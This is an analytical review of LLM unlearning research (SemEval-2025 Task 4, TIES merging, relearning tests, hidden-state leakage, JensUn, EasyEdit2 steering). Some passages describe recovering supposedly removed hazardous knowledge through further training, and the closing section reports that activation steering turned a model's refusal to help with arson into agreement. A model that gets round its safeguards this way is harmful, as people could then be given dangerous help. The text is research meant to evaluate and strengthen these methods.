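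They also examined how the over-forgetting adapter trained. For the first 0.8 epochs, its scores on the forget and retain sets fell together. The retain scores then recovered, although passage completion fluctuated. The angle between the weight changes before and after this turning point was roughly 70 to 85 degrees. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the later training mostly moved the weights in a new direction and did not undo the first phase. The model seems to repair the initial damage to the retain set by relearning those examples, which may be why it does worse on knowledge outside both sets.

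### Merging with TIES

The simplest way to merge two adapters is to average their weight changes. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two problems with this. A change that matters to one model shrinks when it is averaged with a negligible change from another, and changes with opposite signs cancel. Their method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each model, keep the largest changes by absolute size and set the rest to zero. The density is the share to keep.
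2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** Average only the nonzero changes that have the elected sign.

The method then scales the result and adds it to the original weights. Here is an invented example with five weights and a density of 0.8, so each adapter loses its smallest change.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
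|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter A | +0.9 | −0.6 | +0.05 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Adapter B | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| A after trimming | +0.9 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| B after trimming | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | − | + | − |
| TIES result | +0.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Plain average | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.125 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

Both methods give the same result for weights 1 and 4, where the adapters agree and nothing is trimmed. For weight 2, the adapters disagree, and A's larger change is kept in full, while the plain average keeps only a third of it. For weights 3 and 5, trimming removes one change and leaves the other at full size.

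With only two adapters, the larger change wins the "election". The procedure doesn't take forgetting or retention into account, so only testing can show whether the merged model falls between its two parent models.

Xu and colleagues tried densities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and 0.8 worked best. The merged model forgot too much at 0.6 and too little at 1. They suspect that heavy trimming removes changes that protect the retain set. Another possible explanation is that a lower density can make some of the merged changes larger, because trimming one adapter's change stops it from diluting the other's, as with weight 5.

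### Local and online results

The table compares the team's tests on the public documents with the organizers' tests on the private ones, all for the 7-billion-parameter model. AILS-NTUA, from the National Technical University of Athens, won the competition.

| Test | Model | Final score | Task score | Membership score | AUC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Forgets too much | 0.481 | 0.968 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.431 |
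| Local | Forgets too little | 0.504 | 0.659 | 0.364 | 0.818 | 0.491 |
| Local | Merged | 0.806 | 0.939 | 0.997 | 0.501 | 0.480 |
| Online | Merged | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | not published | 0.471 |
| Online | AILS-NTUA | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | not published | 0.443 |

In local evaluation, merging raised the final score by 0.325 over the over-forgetting model. Almost all of that gain came from the membership score; MMLU rose by 0.049 and the task score fell by 0.029. The two original models had AUCs of 0.022 and 0.818, and the merged model's AUC happened to be almost exactly 0.5.

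The score depended heavily on the merging method. Linear merging, a weighted average, scored 0.244, well below either parent model. Two other methods, magnitude pruning and a version of TIES that drops changes at random, reached about 0.56. Xu and colleagues credit the three steps of TIES for the difference, but they report only final scores for the alternatives, so it isn't clear which component failed. The format of the adapters may also have contributed. LoRA stores each weight change as the product of two smaller matrices, and averaging those matrices separately does not give the average of the products. The paper doesn't specify whether the team merged the matrices or their products.

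Xu and colleagues also don't compare the merged model with a single adapter trained at intermediate settings. They justify merging by arguing that good settings are hard, and sometimes impossible, to find. But Premptis and colleagues reached a local average of 0.751 over three runs without merging. They used gradient ascent on small chunks of the forget set, mixed with seven times as many retain examples. The merged model's 0.806 comes from a single seed, at the density that did best on the same local data.

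Later studies of models that handle both images and text report mixed results for merging. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), TIES-Merging did too little to preserve the knowledge the model should keep and led to catastrophic forgetting. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) uses merging to combine adapters from successive deletion requests, but warns that direct merging can cancel some of the forgetting or spread it to knowledge the model should keep.

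The merged model's task score and MMLU accuracy were nearly the same in the online test as in the local one. Its membership score fell from 0.997 to 0.048, which lowered the final score to 0.487, still enough for second place. If the membership score had stayed the same, the system would have beaten AILS-NTUA by about 0.1. The system came fifth with the 1-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.483.

Xu and colleagues report placing second among 26 teams. The organizers' paper gives 26 teams in its abstract but 24 in its main text. Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce and colleagues (2025), in *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, count 14 valid participants for the larger model and 24 for the smaller one.

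### Two readings of 0.048

A membership score of 0.048 means that the AUC was 0.476 away from 0.5, so it was either 0.024 or 0.976, but the score doesn't show which. At 0.976, the model would still have recognised nearly all the forgotten biographies. At 0.024, it would have assigned them much lower probabilities than texts it had never seen.

Ramakrishna and colleagues take it as a sign that the information was "not completely removed from model parameter space", which would fit an AUC of 0.976. Xu and colleagues suggest that it came from a difference between the local and online datasets, which could have moved the AUC in either direction.

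Some evidence supports the organizers' reading. *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested the competition's benchmark and found that the AUC under NPO stayed high after ten epochs, even as the model lost the ability to reproduce the forget set. A high AUC can also accompany a good task score. When Premptis and colleagues trained for four epochs per chunk, they got a task score of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.94, but with seven epochs the AUC was 0.29. This sensitivity to training length makes the team's explanation plausible too, because a balance tuned on one set of documents could easily be lost on another.

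Over-forgetting nevertheless seems more likely. The team's own over-forgetting model had almost the same scores, with a task score of 0.968 and a membership score of 0.045. The online model's output also looks more damaged than forgetting alone would explain.

A retrained model helps to show this. Premptis and colleagues approximated one by fine-tuning the original OLMo on the retain set only. It had never seen the forget set's invented biographies, but its completions of them had a ROUGE-L of 0.59 because all these biographies follow the same template. ZJUKLAB's online model scored 0.02 at most. The exact figure is uncertain because the organizers seem to have swapped ZJUKLAB's row with that of the third-placed team, YNU, in their breakdown of the results. The harmonic mean in the row labelled ZJUKLAB is YNU's task score, 0.834, and the one in YNU's row is ZJUKLAB's, 0.944. Such a low overlap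 means that the model had lost the template as well as the personal details. However, the membership test used only the Wikipedia biographies, so this evidence doesn't establish what the AUC was.

The retrained model's task score was 0.844, a tenth below ZJUKLAB's. The competition therefore rewarded models for forgetting more than a model that had never seen the data. The best possible AUC is also slightly below 0.5. It was 0.449 for the retrained model, and Xu and colleagues measured 0.46 for the original OLMo, probably because the two groups of biographies differ slightly. The competition's formula gives the retrained model a membership score of 0.90, while the merged model got 0.997 in the local test.

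### "6 6 6"

Xu and colleagues also looked at what their model wrote. Asked for the e-mail address of Lorette Fuchsia, one of the invented people in the forget set, it answered "6 6 6 6" and kept repeating the digit. It still gave the correct birth date for Fredericka Amber, who was in the retain set. But when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it again answered with a string of sixes.

To measure the damage, they wrote 50 common-knowledge questions in the same form as the forget set's questions. The share the model answered correctly fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 after. The same system had a near-ideal local AUC of 0.501. The AUC compares the losses of two groups of texts, so it can be perfect even if the model answers questions with nonsense.

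The task score did not reflect the problem because it covers only the forget set, where "6 6 6" counts as a success, and the retain set, where the model had just been trained to give the right answers. The Eiffel Tower is in neither set. The score also departs from the definition of unlearning, as Lorette Fuchsia's address shows. The organizers built every invented address from the person's first and last name, followed by "@me.com". A model that had never seen her biography could have worked out her address from the others, and the retrained model did get about a fifth of the questions about forgotten invented people right for this reason. Under the competition's rules, a correct guess counts as a failure to forget.

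MMLU was supposed to catch general damage, but accuracy fell only from 0.494 before unlearning to 0.480 after merging. MMLU is typically scored by which answer option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. The collapse also seems tied to short factual questions like "What is the birth date of John Smith?", which MMLU's questions don't much resemble. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) introduced a benchmark that checks for this failure, with questions that resemble the forget set in sentence structure or names but ask about something else.

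Xu and colleagues argue that the model repeats sixes because the invented biographies are full of digits, and repeating a common digit is an easy way to avoid the forbidden answers. As in the ReLearn paper, they blame reverse optimization, under which the model "inevitably degrades under sustained pressure". The failure of the group's own NPO system supports that argument.

The winning system broke down in a similar way. Premptis and colleagues report that it often answered with strings such as "10 10 10", even to general questions. Most of the gibberish disappeared in the samples they printed when they updated the weights after every example, even though they still used gradient ascent and gave the model no replacement answers. Only the completion of an invented biography that the model was meant to forget remained incoherent, and MMLU accuracy rose to 0.519, above its starting point. They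 didn't submit this version because it took too long to train. Its AUC was 0.337, and by the competition's formula it would have scored about 0.69 locally, less than the 0.751 of the version that wrote "10 10 10".

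## What is removed and what is only suppressed, and how steering differs

When researchers report that a model has lost an address, they may mean that it no longer prints the address, or that its internal representations, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading a question, no longer carry it. They may also mean that further training can't bring it back. Each claim needs its own test, and a model can pass one and fail another. For example, an address might leave no trace in the internal representations and still return after a little more training.

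In the introduction to the ReLearn paper, Xu and colleagues call for techniques that remove unauthorized knowledge "from the parameters" of a model, but they measured forgetting only in the model's outputs. They also looked inside the network, but didn't measure how much of the forgotten information remained, and they report no relearning test. The SemEval paper tested outputs and the loss on forgotten texts, so it doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed from the parameters either.

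### "Illusory forgetting"

At the end of the SemEval paper, Xu and colleagues criticise the whole field. Citing five earlier critiques, they write that current unlearning methods are impractical and that evaluations don't assess how well unlearned models generalise. They add that benchmarks encourage overfitting to the training set, which creates "illusory forgetting". They trace these problems to the lack of a clearly defined objective that applies everywhere.

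The point about generalisation has the best support. Their own system answered a question about the Eiffel Tower with a string of sixes, which the competition's score didn't detect. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, asked each forget-set question in 15 wordings and counted it as forgotten only if the model failed every time. This raised measured accuracy on supposedly forgotten facts by up to 43 percentage points compared with asking once. Some of that increase comes from giving the model more attempts, since the original model's accuracy also rose, by 31 points.

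The complaint about objectives is only partly right. Behaving like a retrained model is a clear objective, but it is hard to check whether a model meets it, and the benchmarks often reward something else.

Xu and colleagues advise against "overloading" unlearning with goals such as resistance to relearning. They want researchers to prioritise "on-demand unlearning", which they don't define, and robust evaluation that serves practical policy needs. They also recommend positive training signals, such as ReLearn's data augmentation.

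### The case for setting relearning aside

The advice makes most sense for a company that runs a chatbot and receives a request to delete an address. Its users see only the model's answers, and they can't train the model unless the company publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service. A method that reliably stops the model from printing the address, without damaging the model, would meet much of the practical need. No method can be expected to stop a model from learning the address again if someone puts it back into the training data, because even a model retrained from scratch without the address would then learn it.

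Relearning tests can also mislead. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests may teach a model the information they are meant to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on up to 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its accuracy still rose on held-out questions, which Feng and colleagues say were about different people. TOFU's invented authors evidently share patterns that help a model guess, as the invented e-mail addresses in the SemEval data did.

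The result also depends on how researchers determine the model's answer. Further training restored unlearned models' accuracy on questions about hazardous biology when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter, A to D, as the answer. Accuracy did not recover in the same way when they compared the probabilities of the written answers instead, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

New learning doesn't explain every recovery, though. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training an unlearned model on a handful of retain-set examples raised its accuracy on such questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology.

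### Recovery from text without the answers

The definition of unlearning already requires resistance to some kinds of relearning. A model that had never seen Priya Gupta's address wouldn't start printing it after training on text that neither contains the address nor helps anyone guess it, so an unlearned model shouldn't either.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) tested whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered. It used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then trained the model on part of the forgotten material, leaving out every mention of one book per author. The original model could name one of these books, *Le Petit Sultan*, but the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After the further training, the model named the book again. This kind of recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been brief, and less often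 when it had run longer.

Hu and colleagues also used a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where a language model rated answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92 and the NPO model averaged 1. After training on general public information that didn't contain the answers, the NPO model averaged 5.08. Unlike in the book-title test, some of this gain may be restored fluency, since an unlearned model that writes gibberish gets a low rating even if it retains the knowledge.

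In that second experiment, they unlearned with LoRA adapters, which they found especially easy to reverse. ReLearn and the SemEval system both use LoRA.

A simpler experiment suggests why recovery is possible. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred a varying number of times, then made it forget them. They next trained it on text that included "Anthony" but gave no information about "Mark". If the pair had originally occurred seven times, the model produced the pair in every test. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one occurrence it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not broken the association between them.

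Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, attribute much of the effect to sentence structure. They made Llama-2-7b-chat forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. Training on questions about the names of different authors brought back more of the forgotten names than training on other facts about the same ten authors. They argue that unlearning mostly suppresses the template "The full name of the author is" and affects the name itself less. Once training on similar questions restores the template, the model can give the name again.

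Yoon and colleagues therefore rewrote the forget-set questions in varied forms before applying gradient ascent. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, the names did not return in their relearning test. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was meant to retain, with ROUGE-L on the retain set rising from 0.10 to 0.41. ReLearn rewrites each question in four ways, which might give it some of the same protection. But gradient ascent directly lowered the probability of the original answers, and ReLearn never trains on those answers.

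Other results are less encouraging for methods that train replacement answers. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse were far more vulnerable to relearning than models treated with unlearning methods. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that rejection-based methods were generally less resistant to relearning than NPO and gradient ascent with the descent term. ReLearn's vague answers aren't refusals, but they also cover up the old answer with a new one.

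*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes the comparison needed to answer Feng and colleagues' objection. Researchers trained several unlearned models, and a retrained one, on TOFU's forget set. Models unlearned with GA, NPO or "I don't know" answers recovered the material rapidly. The paper's own method slowed recovery, but not as much as retraining did. This training supplied the forgotten answers to every model, so the difference in speed is better evidence of leftover knowledge than the recovery itself.

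### What hidden states retain

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically how a model's internal representations, also called hidden states, can keep a secret that never reaches the output. The scores for the next token are $W_Uh+b$, where $h$ is the last layer's hidden state. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving $h$ in some direction $v$ has nearly that effect, information stored along $v$ is almost invisible in the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as a limit on how far the effect of $v$ departs from a uniform shift, and prove that

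$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The left side is the information that the next token $Z$ reveals about the secret $S$, given the preceding text $C$. On the right, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each value of the secret. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing about the secret. The lower bound on the information in the hidden state doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so that information can still be large. The theorem shows that, if such a direction exists, a secret can be suppressed in the output without being erased from the hidden state. It doesn't prove that unlearning methods cause this.

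To look for leakage in practice, they trained a small decoder on each layer's hidden states, using 80% of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. They did this for TOFU, a benchmark of BBC news articles called MUSE-News, and hazardous biology. On the news benchmark, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the articles word for word, but the decoders recovered substantial parts of them. In one example, the NPO model answered 2004, while a decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005.

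Feng and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the decoder learns from forget-set answers. Training a decoder on a retrained model would show how much the decoder could guess, but Reisizadeh and colleagues list no such model in this experiment. Their results still make a clean output weak evidence of erasure.

They also propose PARS, a method that trains the model to make these decoders fail. The table shows their results on MUSE-News before and after further training on a small part of the forget set. Higher scores mean the model reproduces more of the forgotten material. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist relearning.

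| Model | Word-for-word text, before | After | Factual answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GA + GDR | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS resists relearning best, but much of the forgotten text still returns. In the paper's text, PARS's advantage over SAM after relearning is 61% and 19%, but the printed scores give 35% and 10%. Gradient ascent scores 73.2, above the original model's 56.3, so the further training must have taught the model some of the text anew as well as recovering what was forgotten.

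### A nearly irreversible method

Singh and colleagues report much stronger resistance with JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions. In place of the ordinary loss, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

both to move the model's answers towards "No idea" and to keep its retain-set predictions close to the original. The main difference comes at the start of training. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the first token of "No idea". By the formulas that Singh and colleagues derive, the ordinary loss then has a gradient of size 1.98, and the Jensen–Shannon loss one of about 0.05. The retain loss has no gradient yet, because the model hasn't changed, so a large forget gradient would push the model away from its original state unopposed.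 The gentler start lets JensUn train for longer without damaging the model.

They tested it on 100 questions about five historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials. The original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, could answer 76% of them in at least one wording. These are the percentages after 400 steps of unlearning and then after further training:

| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated data | After training on the retain set |
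|---|---|---|---|
| GA + GDR | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| Ordinary loss towards a fixed answer | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU, which disrupts internal representations | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

JensUn's result depends on the number of unlearning steps. After 200 steps, training on the retain set brought accuracy back to 23%. In a harder test, Singh and colleagues took the 400-step model and trained it at length on the forgotten questions from two topics, which raised accuracy on the other three to 15%. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only on single questions, not conversations. Their relearning tests measure the models' answers, so they don't show what remains in the hidden states.

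None of these five teams (Hu, Yoon, Feng, Singh, Reisizadeh and their colleagues) tested ReLearn. The method in the table most similar to ReLearn is probably the one with the ordinary loss, because ReLearn also uses that loss to train replacement answers. That method's recovery from 2% to 43% is a reason for concern, but ReLearn's varied questions and answers could lead to a different result.

JensUn also weakens the case against "overloading". After 400 steps, an automated judge rated its general answers about as good as the original model's, so it resisted relearning without becoming less useful. Singh and colleagues also argue that privacy law requires deleted information to be impossible to recover. If they are right, the policy needs that Xu and colleagues cite include preventing recovery, the goal that Xu and colleagues would set aside.

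Their advice seems reasonable for a hosted model that nobody will train again, but it is much harder to defend for models with public weights, the kind Xu and colleagues used in their experiments. Most of the field still aims for unlearning that resists relearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes relearning as a frequently used test, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still lists vulnerability to relearning as a critical problem.

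### Steering with EasyEdit2

Steering changes what a model writes without changing its weights. *EasyEdit2* (Ziwen Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for steering. Haoming Xu is the fourth of its ten authors. The group's earlier toolkit, EasyEdit, altered models permanently.

One of its core methods is contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts from pairs of examples, one showing the desired behaviour and one showing the opposite, such as a cheerful and a gloomy reply. The model processes both, and CAA averages the differences between their hidden states at a chosen layer $\ell$:

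$$v_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^{+})-h_\ell(x_i^{-})\big),\qquad h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell.$$

The average $v_\ell$ is the steering vector. As the model generates text, the toolkit multiplies this vector by a strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the hidden state. In an invented example with two dimensions (real hidden states have thousands), two pairs have differences of (2, −1) and (2, −3). The steering vector is then (2, −2), and a strength of 0.5 adds (1, −1) to the hidden state.

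The toolkit also supports steering by prompt and LM-Steer, which applies a learned linear transformation to the model's output embeddings. Users can use the library's ready-made vectors and combine them, for instance with TIES-Merging.

Ziwen Xu and colleagues tested steering on safety and sentiment. For safety, they gave models 1,200 prompts and measured the percentage of outputs that an automated service rated below 0.5 for toxicity. For sentiment, they measured the percentage that a classifier judged positive. They scored fluency from short word sequences.

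| Model | Method | Safety | Fluency | Sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 58.29 | 4.619 | 59.38 | 4.901 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CAA | 64.72 | 4.662 | 72.76 | 4.949 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LM-Steer | 63.80 | 4.422 | 60.38 | 4.147 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Automatic prompt | 58.96 | 4.481 | 66.96 | 4.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.38 | 4.708 | 55.54 | 5.029 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 66.88 | 4.371 | 66.32 | 5.050 |
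| Qwen2.5-7B | LM-Steer | 73.47 | 4.425 | 59.38 | 3.320 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Automatic prompt | 60.13 | 4.676 | 62.16 | 4.140 |

CAA improved Gemma's safety and sentiment scores without reducing fluency, although more than a third of the outputs still failed the safety test. LM-Steer gave Qwen the best safety score, but in the sentiment test it raised the score by less than four points and reduced fluency from 5.029 to 3.320.

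The paper lists "targeted knowledge forgetting" among the uses of steering, but its benchmark experiments cover only safety and sentiment. Steering deletes nothing. In one example, a steered Gemma model names Donald Trump as the current US president instead of Joe Biden. The weights that produced the Biden answer are unchanged, so it returns when someone switches the steering off. No information is lost even at the layer where CAA acts, because subtracting the vector restores the original hidden state exactly. Steering could therefore keep an address out of a model's answers, but only while the model's operator leaves it on. Ziwen Xu and colleagues count this reversibility as an advantage, which it is for adjusting tone but not for deleting personal data.

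They warn that increasing the steering strength doesn't consistently improve results and can make behaviour unstable. They suspect that a single vector may combine competing objectives, or that hidden states respond nonlinearly. The toolkit can also remove safeguards. In their safety example, a model that had refused to help with arson agrees to after steering, and they call for rigorous safety checks on any use of the toolkit.
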